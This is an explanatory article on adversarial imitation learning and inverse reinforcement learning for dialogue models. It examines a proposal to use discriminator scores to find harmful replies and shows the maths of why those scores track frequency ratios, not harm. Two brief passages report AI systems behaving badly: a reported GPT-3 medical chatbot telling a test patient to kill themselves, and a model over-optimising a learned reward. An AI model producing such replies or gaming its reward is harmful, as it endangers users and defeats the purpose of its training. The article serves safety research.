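# Using imitation-learning discriminators to find harmful replies in dialogue models

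## Imitation learning applied to conversation

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. In conversation, the recordings are prompts together with the replies people gave, and the program (the imitator) learns to reply as those people did. Some of these methods also train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the recorded replies from the imitator's and scores each reply by how much it resembles the recorded ones. *Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025) proposed also using this score to find replies that score highly although they are incoherent or toxic, and flagging them as signs of what could go wrong in a dialogue system.

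One experiment applied imitation learning to lines from films. For the prompt "i was just wondering", the next line in the film is "wondering what?". The imitator produced "ok what? she good?", which makes no obvious sense, yet the discriminator gave it one of its highest scores. This might point to a weakness that other dialogue models share, or it might equally mean that the discriminator, a small classifier, has learned to score replies with question marks highly.

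### A decision problem with the reward missing

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of decisions. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The learner's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

Conversation fits this scheme easily, except for the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. Adding the token to the end of the text gives the new state. For example, "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is", and the next token is "blue". Kasmanoff and Zalkikar instead treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply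 as the action, and the exchange ends after that reply. In both cases, the policy is the model that writes the replies.

Neither version supplies a reward. We can score a chess program by its wins and check whether a program multiplied two integers correctly, but we have no comparable test for a good answer to "i was just wondering".

Some researchers have written reward functions for dialogue by hand. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that rewarded replies for being informative, coherent and easy to answer, and argues that no handwritten list can cover everything that matters. *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) adds that handwritten rewards are hard to maintain, transfer poorly between domains, and can lose accuracy as the conversation gets more complex. They can also reward harmful replies,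 since an insult can be informative, coherent and easy to answer.

Better models have not removed the difficulty. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) start from the same asymmetry. In many fields, an expert can quickly recognise a good answer and may be able to collect many of them, but cannot write down a reliable way to score one. Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning came from reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic checker. That method can't be used where no checker exists, which leaves only the examples to learn from.

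### Copying the replies directly

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use recorded replies. It applies ordinary supervised learning, with each prompt as the input and the recorded reply as the correct output, and adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. The standard way to train a language model is to have it predict each next word from the real words before it, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) shows that this is behavioural cloning with a particular choice of loss function. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the same term to supervised fine-tuning, the routine step of training an already trained language model further on example responses.

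The weakness appears when the model continues its own text, because during training it only continued text that people had written. One odd word produces a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next word more likely to be odd too.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the number of mistakes a model makes when its own output becomes its input. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert would have reached. Over T steps, it would make about Tε mistakes if they did not compound, but the expected number can be as high as T²ε when they do. The paper gives an exact formula for one sequence-prediction problem. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the result is roughly 1.9 mistakes, compared with 0.2 without compounding.

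Researchers disagreed about how much compounding error matters for real language models, and Arora and colleagues measured it. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia, each 50 tokens long, for up to 512 tokens. Another copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia text, stood in for the human author. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The model's error was 61% larger than it would have been without compounding when it always took its most likely next token, and 39% larger when it drew tokens at random according to its own probabilities. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the stand-in author is itself a language model, but the error grew in the way the theory predicts.

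GPT-2 is an old model, but the problem persists. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) addresses the same drift in models that learn from a stronger "teacher" model over several turns. It adds that if the student writes the whole conversation up to some point, the teacher's guidance from there on can also become unreliable.

Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, collecting the situations it gets into, and asking the expert what to do in each. This isn't possible with a film script because the screenwriter isn't available to answer. The corpus contains one line after "i was just wondering" and does not include the screenwriter's best response to "ok what? she good?".

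### The adversarial game

Work on generating images produced a way to train on the model's own output without consulting the expert again. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator receives both generated and real samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to classify samples more accurately and updating the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real.

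In theory, given enough capacity and training, the generated samples eventually match the real data exactly. The discriminator then outputs one half for every sample because it cannot distinguish generated samples from real ones.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) adapts generative adversarial networks from images to behaviour. A policy replaces the generator, and the discriminator classifies pairs of state and action. In each round, the policy acts, and the discriminator then trains on a mixture of the policy's pairs and the expert's. A reinforcement-learning step then shifts the policy towards actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, using the discriminator's output in place of the missing reward. Because the policy trains on situations that its own actions brought about, it gets a training signal in situations where behavioural cloning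 provides none.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a humanoid figure. On the humanoid task, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of example data they tried. Cloning did better on a reaching task, where it needed fewer examples. GAIL also needed many trial runs, about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to produce the experts.

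Every control task in those experiments had a true cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Ho and Ermon used it to train the experts, withheld it from the imitators, and then used it to evaluate them. They could therefore check whether imitators that resembled the expert also did the task well. Film dialogue has no equivalent cost function for this check. "Expert" is also a slightly misleading word here, because the expert in a film corpus is the screenwriter, whose lines include those written for villains.

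The advantage over cloning may also be smaller in this kind of conversation. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar capped each utterance at five tokens and treated each exchange as complete after one reply, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

### Behaviour, or the reward behind it

GAIL learns to reproduce behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to records of the routes taxi drivers chose. An imitator trained on one driver's record would drive similar routes. Inverse reinforcement learning would try to infer how the driver weighed, say, time against distance, which might still be useful in a city the driver had never visited.

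Ho and Ermon point out that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms must run reinforcement learning repeatedly while searching for a reward, and that the resulting reward still does not specify how the learner should act. GAIL instead learns the policy directly.

The discriminator is the closest thing to a reward that GAIL produces. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar stress that GAIL, as an imitation learning method, cannot recover the true reward underlying a conversation, and that the discriminator gives only a proxy for it. Such a reward may not exist, though Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke simply assume that people in a dialogue follow one.

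Researchers use these terms more loosely than this distinction suggests. Sun and van der Schaar classify GAIL as imitation learning, but they describe both families as ways of matching the expert's distribution of behaviour. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a discriminator to separate example responses from a language model's own, use its score as a reward, and say the procedure is inspired by inverse reinforcement learning. Whatever the method is called, the discriminator learns only to separate one set of replies from another, and no step of GAIL involves labelling a reply as kind, true or safe.

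### Where the proposal came from

In 2017, Li, Monroe and colleagues, inspired by the Turing test, trained a dialogue model against a discriminator. A year later, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (a different Li) recast that method as adversarial imitation learning, then developed a version that used inverse reinforcement learning. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, at New York University, started from the 2018 paper. They describe their work in its code repository, *limitation-learning*, as the final project for an autumn 2020 course on deep reinforcement learning. They posted their paper on arXiv on 15 August 2025 with the comment "Paper from 2021".

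The film experiment therefore used the technology of 2020. Both networks are small recurrent ones, a design that reads text one word at a time and that larger language models have since replaced, and their vocabulary has 1,929 tokens. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar left experiments on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, for future work. In 2026, Bou and colleagues used much the same method with large language models as both imitator and discriminator, and their discriminators had up to 32 billion parameters. On three tasks with checkable answers, their imitator did about as well as models trained with the checker itself. This does not show that the 2020 proposal works, because they aimed to improve answers and did not search for harmful ones, but it does make the film experiment a poor guide to what a discriminator can detect today.

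The repository also describes a larger hope of training both networks to equilibrium, then sending prompts to publicly available chatbots and running their replies through the discriminator to learn about the chatbots. But at the equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues describe, the discriminator gives every reply the same score, so the plan can only work if training stops before that point.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar wanted to catch harm before deployment. They cite an October 2020 news report about a medical chatbot, built on GPT-3, that told a test patient to kill themselves. They argue that high-scoring bad replies show what a dialogue model might produce if nobody intervenes. That argument depends on two claims that are easily confused: that the flagged reply is harmful, and that the target system (the dialogue system whose harmful replies one wants to find) would ever produce it.

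The medical chatbot's reply was harmful, and the chatbot did produce it. The imitator produced "ok what? she good?", but that reply harms nobody. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar also ran random strings of words through the discriminator, and a few scored highly even though no dialogue model had produced them. A film villain's death threat is harmful and could score well simply because it is real film dialogue, so a high score would not show whether a company's customer-service bot would ever say it.

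## What the discriminator's score measures

The discriminator in the film experiment takes a prompt s and a reply a and outputs D(s,a), an estimate of the probability that the imitator wrote the reply. Lines from the films should therefore score near 0 and the imitator's replies near 1. (Goodfellow and colleagues used the opposite convention, in which a high output means "real".) Kasmanoff and Zalkikar turn the score into a reward, r = −log D, using the natural logarithm. The reward is large when the reply looks like a film line.

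### The training objective

Training adjusts the discriminator according to this expression:

E_imitator[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))]

E is the average over the imitator's replies in the first term and over the expert's in the second. Both logarithms are negative, so the sum rises towards zero as D approaches 1 on the imitator's replies and 0 on the expert's. A good discriminator therefore makes the expression as large as possible.

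*Limitation Learning* says that the discriminator "attempts to minimize" the expression, but with the paper's labels of 0 for the expert and 1 for the imitator, the discriminator should maximise it. If a discriminator outputs 0.9 for every imitator reply and 0.1 for every film line, the expression equals 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the outputs are reversed, it equals 2 log 0.1, or about −4.61, so minimising would favour the discriminator that is wrong about every line. Ho and Ermon use the same expression and train the discriminator to increase it.

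The slip is probably only in the wording. Machine-learning software usually minimises a loss, and the usual loss for this task is the same expression with its sign changed. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar also report that their discriminator learned to tell film lines from imitations. But a discriminator built from the text alone would give its highest rewards to the replies most typical of the imitator.

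### The best possible discriminator

Take a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the expert gives a particular reply to it, and q the probability that the imitator does. That reply contributes this much to the objective:

q log D + p log(1 − D)

The first term grows as D rises and the second grows as D falls. The slope with respect to D is q/D − p/(1 − D), which is zero when q(1 − D) = pD. Solving for D gives the best possible output:

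D* = q / (q + p)

The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the maximum is at this value. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the result in 2014, with the labels reversed. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If a fair coin decides whether the expert or the imitator replies, and we see only the reply, the chance that the imitator wrote it is q/(q + p).

The prompt's probability drops out of the score because both sides answer the same prompts. In longer tasks, the score also depends on how likely each side is to reach a given situation. Ho and Ermon compare how often each side reaches a situation and then takes a given action there, so an ordinary action can look like the imitator's just because it follows a situation that only the imitator reaches. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's exchanges avoid this complication because they end after one reply.

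Putting D* into the reward gives:

r* = −log D* = log(1 + p/q)

The reward depends only on p/q, the ratio of how often people give a reply to how often the imitator gives it. A reply that both give 60% of the time gets the same reward as one that both give once in a million times. The reward falls towards 0 when the imitator gives a reply far more often than people do, and it grows without limit as the imitator's frequency approaches 0 for a reply that people do give. A reply's meaning affects the reward only through how often people and the imitator give it.

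### Four replies to one prompt

Suppose that "i was just wondering" had only four possible replies, with the invented probabilities below.

| Reply | Expert (p) | Imitator (q) | D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wondering what?" | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| "about what?" | 0.389 | 0.289 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| "nobody asked you" (rude) | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| "bleach cures that" (a harmful oddity) | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

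The rude reply gets the highest reward because people give it ten times as often as the imitator does. The advice about bleach gets the lowest because the imitator gives it ten times as often as people do.

In this example, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's rule would flag the rude reply, which the imitator gives once in a thousand times, and miss the advice about bleach, which it gives once in a hundred. Someone looking for harmful replies that the imitator overuses would do better to start at the bottom of the ranking. They would still have to read the replies there, because every harmless reply that the imitator overuses also ranks at the bottom.

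A high reward on a harmful reply does indicate that continued training would push this imitator towards saying "nobody asked you" more often. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar make a similar point when they write that the reward gives insight into what the network might have produced if its training had gone differently.

The lowest and highest rewards in the table, 0.10 and 2.40, both belong to rare replies. The expert and the imitator each give one of the two ordinary replies 98.9% of the time, and even the best possible discriminator would identify a reply's author correctly only about 55% of the time. Despite the wide range of individual rewards, the averages are close, at 0.68 for the imitator's replies and 0.73 for the expert's.

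A real discriminator also has the least data on rare replies. A sample of 1,000 imitator replies has a 37% chance of not containing "nobody asked you", which would make it look as if the imitator never says it. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the ideal D* from an "empirical discriminator", a network that only approximates D* because it is trained on a finite dataset. Film dialogue makes the approximation harder because a prompt usually has only one recorded reply. The network has to use replies to other prompts to estimate how else people would have answered.

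### Replies that neither side gives

A fifth reply, "spoon because the seventeen", never comes from people or the imitator, so the formula for D* becomes 0/0. The reply contributes nothing to the objective whatever value D takes, so training does not push D toward any particular value. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator does not need to be defined for such cases.

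The neural network still outputs a score for replies unlike any it was trained on. Its weights were fitted to other replies, so this score depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. If question marks happened to be more common in film lines than in the imitator's replies, a random string containing a question mark might get a high reward.

Nearly all possible replies are in this position. The film experiment's vocabulary allows about 27 quadrillion strings of five tokens, and the adversarial stage of training used 12,000 prompts. A language model gives every string some tiny probability, so q is never exactly zero, and the formula would give a reward of zero to any string that people never say. But training will almost certainly never draw that string, so the network isn't trained to give it that reward.

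For strings outside the training data, the reward does not estimate p/q, so a high score on a random string is evidence about the discriminator. The theory therefore does not support Kasmanoff and Zalkikar's view that their few high-scoring random strings are crucial to understanding conversational models.

### What happens as the imitator improves

Once the imitator is perfect, D* is one half everywhere, and every reply that people or the imitator give has a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. In the four-reply example, the rude reply falls from 2.40 to 0.69 and the advice about bleach rises from 0.10 to 0.69. These rewards change only because the imitator has changed, since people still give both replies exactly as often as before.

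Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function. Ho and Ermon had described it as a "local cost function", which gives the direction of the policy's next update, and had not presented it as a reward function.

The signal can fade well before the imitator is perfect. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, with the best possible discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The objective's lowest possible value is therefore about −1.386. In the four-reply example, the objective is already −1.366, although the imitator gives the advice about bleach ten times too often.

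A real network would not output exactly one half for every reply at this point, so someone could still rank replies by its scores, but the remaining differences would come from estimation error. Before that point, the ranking depends on when training stops, because the imitator's probabilities keep changing. A harmful reply near the top after one round may be in the middle a few rounds later.

### Scores learned from pairs

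Some recent systems train the discriminator on pairs of replies. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) had small language models (the students) learn from replies written by GPT-5 Chat (the teacher), an OpenAI model whose token probabilities they could not see. For each prompt, their discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply higher than the student's. The score can be any real number. The loss for one pair is log(1 + exp(student's score − teacher's score)), which is small when the teacher's reply scores much higher.

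They prove that the ideal score for a reply y is:

log[teacher's probability of y / negative-sample probability of y] + c(x)

The negative samples are the student replies that the discriminator trains against, and c(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. For each pair of replies i and j, the proof averages the loss over two cases, one where the teacher gives i and the student gives j, and one where they are swapped. This average is smallest when the score of i minus the score of j equals the log ratio of i minus the log ratio of j. Setting each reply's score to its log ratio satisfies this for all pairs at once. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible replies, each with positive probability under both the teacher and the student, and a discriminator that can represent any score function.

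For the four replies above, the ideal scores would be −0.15, 0.30, 2.30 and −2.30, plus the constant c(x). The order is the same as before, since both kinds of score rise with p/q. But pairwise training only compares replies to the same prompt, so it leaves c(x) undetermined. This matters in a search for harmful replies, because the highest-scoring replies across a corpus could come largely from prompts with a high constant. The film experiment's discriminator does not have this problem in theory, because its output has to be a probability.

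Ma and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two kinds of reply, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ideal score is then log 16, or about 2.77, higher for A than for B. If half of the negative samples instead come from earlier versions of the student, which gave A and B equally often, A makes up 35% of the negative samples and B 65%. The gap then shrinks to about 2.01, even though neither the teacher nor the current student has changed.

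They chose this mixture to keep the score from swinging with every update of the student. In their experiments, training on the mixture beat training on current replies alone by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, as rated by three other language models. The choice of negative samples therefore affects both the theory and what a student learns. Two teams with the same teacher and student could get different scores for the same harmful reply if they kept different old replies.

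### Guided cost learning

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar call their reward a proxy, and the formulas support this, because the discriminator's reward changes whenever the imitator does. A true reward for a reply would describe what the expert was trying to achieve, and it would stay the same regardless of which imitator was being trained. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar name guided cost learning as a worthwhile next step.

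Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, developed the method for robots. It starts from an assumption about the expert, known as the maximum-entropy model: the expert picks each course of action with probability proportional to exp(−cost). Good actions are the most likely, and worse ones become exponentially rarer as their cost rises. With R for the reward (minus the cost), the assumption for a single reply is:

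p = exp(R) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The imitator's probability q does not appear in the formula. If the assumption holds, the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt equals the difference between their log probabilities. With the reward of "wondering what?" set to zero, "about what?" gets −0.43, the rude reply −4.09 and the advice about bleach −6.40. The rude reply, which had the highest score under GAIL, is now third.

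Z is hard to compute because, for five-token replies, it is a sum over those 27 quadrillion strings. Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimate it by sampling actions from the current policy and averaging exp(R)/q over them. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some actions more often than others. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces the actions that contribute most to Z, so guided cost learning alternates between improving the reward and training the policy to produce high-reward actions, which is what "guided" refers to.

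Guided Cost Learning tested its method on a real robot that had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. A hand-written cost function for the plate task had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning placed the plate successfully every time. On the pouring task, the policy trained together with the cost function succeeded 84.7% of the time, but a new policy trained on the finished cost function succeeded only 34% of the time. The paper concludes that, for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. A learned reward may therefore be unreliable on replies unlike those in its training data.

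The method turned out to be closely related to the adversarial game. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two are equivalent if the discriminator has a particular form. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio q/(q + p) from examples. But whoever trains the imitator can usually compute q, so they write it into the formula and leave only the expert's part to learn:

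D = q / (q + exp(R)/Z)

The best discriminator of this form has exp(R)/Z = p, regardless of the imitator. At equilibrium, D still equals one half for every reply, but R no longer becomes constant too. In the four-reply example, R would still be lowest for the advice about bleach after the imitator had become perfect.

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke applied guided cost learning to dialogue in 2018. Their reward model scores each word of a reply given the conversation so far, and they trained it with the sampled estimate of Z described above. They argue that it gives the dialogue model a more precise signal than a classifier does. They used it to generate better replies, not to find harmful ones.

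### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Finn, Christiano and colleagues' discriminator judges a whole sequence of actions at once. Fu, Luo and Levine found that this worked badly in practice because the estimates were too noisy. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, applies the same structure to single state-action pairs. Its discriminator contains a learned function f in place of the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that at the optimum f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action in that state. Under the maximum-entropy model, this is also the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the expert can expect from that state overall.

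For an exchange that ends after one reply, f is therefore log p. The four replies get −0.51, −0.94, −4.61 and −6.91. These values no longer depend on the imitator, but they only measure how often people say something, which behavioural cloning estimates directly. Finn, Christiano and colleagues similarly question whether adversarial training is worthwhile when the model's probabilities are available, and answer that it can produce better samples. Without it, a model too small to fit all of the data tends to spread its probability over everything, including nonsense that lies between the real examples, whereas adversarial training makes it concentrate on fewer, realistic outputs. That is a reason to train an imitator this way, but it doesn't make f more informative about harmful replies.

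A further problem in longer tasks is that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. We cannot tell from demonstrations which of these rewards the expert had. In a maze, a learned reward might be higher for turning left at a junction because left used to lead to the goal. That reward would fail if a wall moved and left no longer led there.

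Fu and colleagues tested this. They learned a reward in a maze, moved the wall, and trained a new policy on that reward. Only their method, with a reward that depended only on the state, reached the goal consistently. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8. When nothing changed between training and testing, their method and GAIL did about equally well.

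The method can provably recover the true reward up to a constant under three main conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the states are sufficiently connected. Conversation does not meet these conditions. If the prompt is the state and the reply is the action, a reward that depends only on the state gives every reply to a prompt the same value, so it cannot distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

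Treating each token as an action means the state includes the reply written so far, so a state-only reward can judge a finished reply, and adding a token has a perfectly predictable result. But it fails the connection condition of Fu and colleagues, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some earlier state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A text can only come from the same text without its last token, so "The color of the sky is" and "The color of the sky is blue" have different predecessors, and no chain of links joins them.

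Later papers state these limits more exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result from economics that, when the dynamics and the discount are fixed, expert behaviour leaves essentially only the added term with Φ undetermined. For an exchange that ends after one reply, that term is one unknown number per prompt, much like the constant in the pairwise theorem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more general settings and adds that the reward can also change freely on anything the expert has zero probability of doing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning are effective for imitation but generally do not identify the true reward without stronger assumptions.

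Within a single prompt, the mathematics supports reading the score as a reward fairly well. The weak point is the maximum-entropy model, which treats a rare reply as one that the expert considers bad. A screenwriter may rarely use a death threat because few scenes call for one, yet may think it the best line in the film. In a corpus of gangster films, the same threat would be common and its inferred reward would be high.

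Researchers have since changed what the discriminator learns by changing its training data or its inputs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the adversarial method to the reasoning that language models write before answering. It labels a model's own reasoning as expert reasoning whenever the final answer matches the expert's, so the score also reflects correctness. This requires answers that a program can compare, and a message like "i was just wondering" has no such answer. Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator to named properties of a response so that a person can see which ones raise the reward. They note that a model can still over-optimise this reward.

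## Training the imitator and the discriminator on text

The formulas for the best possible discriminator assume a fixed imitator. In practice both networks keep changing during training, so the discriminator that someone later inspects may not match the formulas.

### One training round

A round of training on text follows the same steps as GAIL. The imitator replies to a batch of prompts, drawing one word at a time from its probabilities. The discriminator trains on these replies and the expert's, then scores the imitator's replies. The imitator's weights are then adjusted to make its high-scoring replies more likely.

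The two networks can be updated at different rates. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar updated the discriminator five times for every update of the imitator, the same ratio that Li, Monroe and colleagues used in 2017.

Updating the imitator is harder for text than for images. An image generator outputs pixel values, so a slight change in its weights slightly changes the pixels and the discriminator's score. The gradient of that score gives the direction in which to move each weight. A dialogue model outputs probabilities and then draws a word. A small change in its weights might raise the probability of "what" from 0.31 to 0.32, but the drawn word will usually stay the same, and otherwise it will switch to a different word, such as "who". The score of the drawn reply therefore either stays the same or jumps, so it has no useful gradient for updating the weights.

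The average score over all possible replies does have one, because it depends smoothly on the probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, a branch of reinforcement learning, use this. With q(a) for the imitator's probability of reply a and r(a) for its reward:

average reward = Σ q(a) r(a)

slope = Σ r(a) ∇q(a) = Σ q(a) r(a) ∇log q(a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the imitator's weights, and the rewards stay fixed during the step. The second equality holds because the gradient of log q is the gradient of q divided by q. The result is an average over the imitator's own replies, so we can estimate it from a few sampled replies. The discriminator only has to score each one.

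Rewards of the form −log D are always positive, so this rule would make every reply the imitator drew more likely, including the advice about bleach in the four-reply example. Subtracting a baseline fixes that without changing the slope on average. If the baseline is the imitator's average reward in that example, 0.68, the rude reply's reward is about 1.7 above it and the bleach advice's is about 0.6 below it. Li, Monroe and colleagues trained an extra network to predict the baseline. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean also cancels the unknown constant per prompt that pairwise training leaves in the scores.

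Policy gradient can reinforce only the replies that the imitator samples. If the imitator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing "Nobody asked you", that reply would appear in about 0.8% of groups of eight samples. Training therefore covers a small part of what the imitator could say and never uses most of the scores the discriminator could give.

### Why both networks need a warm-up

Developers first train the imitator by behavioural cloning, because an imitator with random weights writes only nonsense. The discriminator would quickly learn to recognise all of it and give every reply about the same low score, leaving no difference in scores for the policy gradient to use. There are too many possible strings for a good reply to appear by luck. The discriminator also needs initial training, because an untrained one gives arbitrary scores and the imitator would learn from those.

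Kasmanoff and Zalkikar cloned first and then reused the trained encoders, which turn an utterance into numbers, in the discriminator. Li, Monroe and colleagues trained their first discriminator on machine replies, half found by searching for the model's best-scoring replies and half drawn at random from the model.

Even with both networks warmed up, their training broke down. Within a few hours, the generator's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose sharply. They suggest that the generator gets slightly worse in some batch by accident, and the discriminator then identifies all its replies as machine-written. The generator gets low rewards for these replies but no example of a good one. To fix this, they used teacher forcing, alternating the adversarial updates with ordinary supervised updates on human replies. The resulting model is therefore partly cloned,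 and its discriminator only ever trained against a generator that cloning kept pulling back towards human replies.

### Rewards for dialogue, 2017 and 2018

A single score for a whole reply doesn't distinguish its good words from its bad ones. Li, Monroe and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". A low score discourages every word equally, although "I" would have been a fine start. They therefore estimated a reward for each word by completing the partial reply five times and averaging the discriminator's scores, so a 20-word reply needs 100 completions. They also trained a discriminator to score partial replies directly, which was much faster but less accurate.

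Three crowdworkers compared each of 200 sampled outputs from the adversarial model with the output of an earlier system that ranked replies by how strongly they were tied to the prompt. The adversarial model won 62% of the single-reply comparisons and lost 18%. On three-turn conversations between two copies of a model, it won 72% and lost 10%.

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke found two weaknesses in this method a year later. The generator could drift towards bland replies, and it could collapse into giving the same reply, sometimes an ungrammatical one, whatever the prompt. Their first model, DG-AIL, adds an entropy term to the generator's objective, which measures how spread out the generator's choices are. The term gives a small bonus to words the generator gave low probability, so putting all the probability on one safe reply lowers its reward. Their second model, DG-AIRL, keeps the entropy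 term and replaces the classifier with their word-by-word reward model, trained by guided cost learning.

They tested five models on film dialogue. Three annotators rated each reply as unusable, usable but generic, or good.

| Model | Unusable | Generic | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| The 2017 adversarial method | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| VHRED, a non-adversarial rival | 63% | 25% | 12% |
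| DG-AIL | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| DG-AIRL | 59% | 28% | 13% |

In direct comparisons, DG-AIRL beat the 2017 method 47% of the time and lost 28%. It beat DG-AIL 36% of the time and lost 27%. So the entropy term seems to account for most of the improvement, and the reward per word for a little more.

The 2017 method did no better here than plain supervised learning, although its original evaluation was favourable. The two evaluations used different data and compared the method with different alternatives, and the 2018 version was a reimplementation. The annotators also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, 59% of the best model's replies were unusable. A discriminator from this period learned mostly from an imitator whose failures were crude, so its task would have been easy and its training would have done little to teach it subtle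 distinctions.

### Generative adversarial distillation

In November 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to much stronger models for a different purpose. A company may want a small model that answers like a large commercial one whose probabilities it cannot see. The usual approach is to clone the large model's answers. The paper added a discriminator and called the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

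The training data consisted of 200,000 replies from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, to prompts that people had sent to public chatbots. The students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each discriminator started as a copy of its student, with an added output that turned the last token's internal state into a single score. It was trained with the same pairwise loss that Ma and colleagues later used. After one warm-up pass through the data, the student and discriminator trained against each other for two more passes, with eight student replies per prompt. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

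GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the results. It wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and marked both answers out of 10. The reported score is the student's share of the two marks, times 100, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. These are the scores on held-out prompts from the same source, called LMSYS:

| Student | Before training | Cloning only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
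| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7, slightly below the largest student's 52.1. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, these scores correspond to about 8.6 and 8.7. Chi and colleagues also picked each student's best-scoring checkpoint, an advantage the teacher did not have. The student's replies were longer too, averaging 439 tokens against the teacher's 329, and GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail. The comparison with cloning is more convincing because human judges agreed with it. In nearly all the comparisons they made, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

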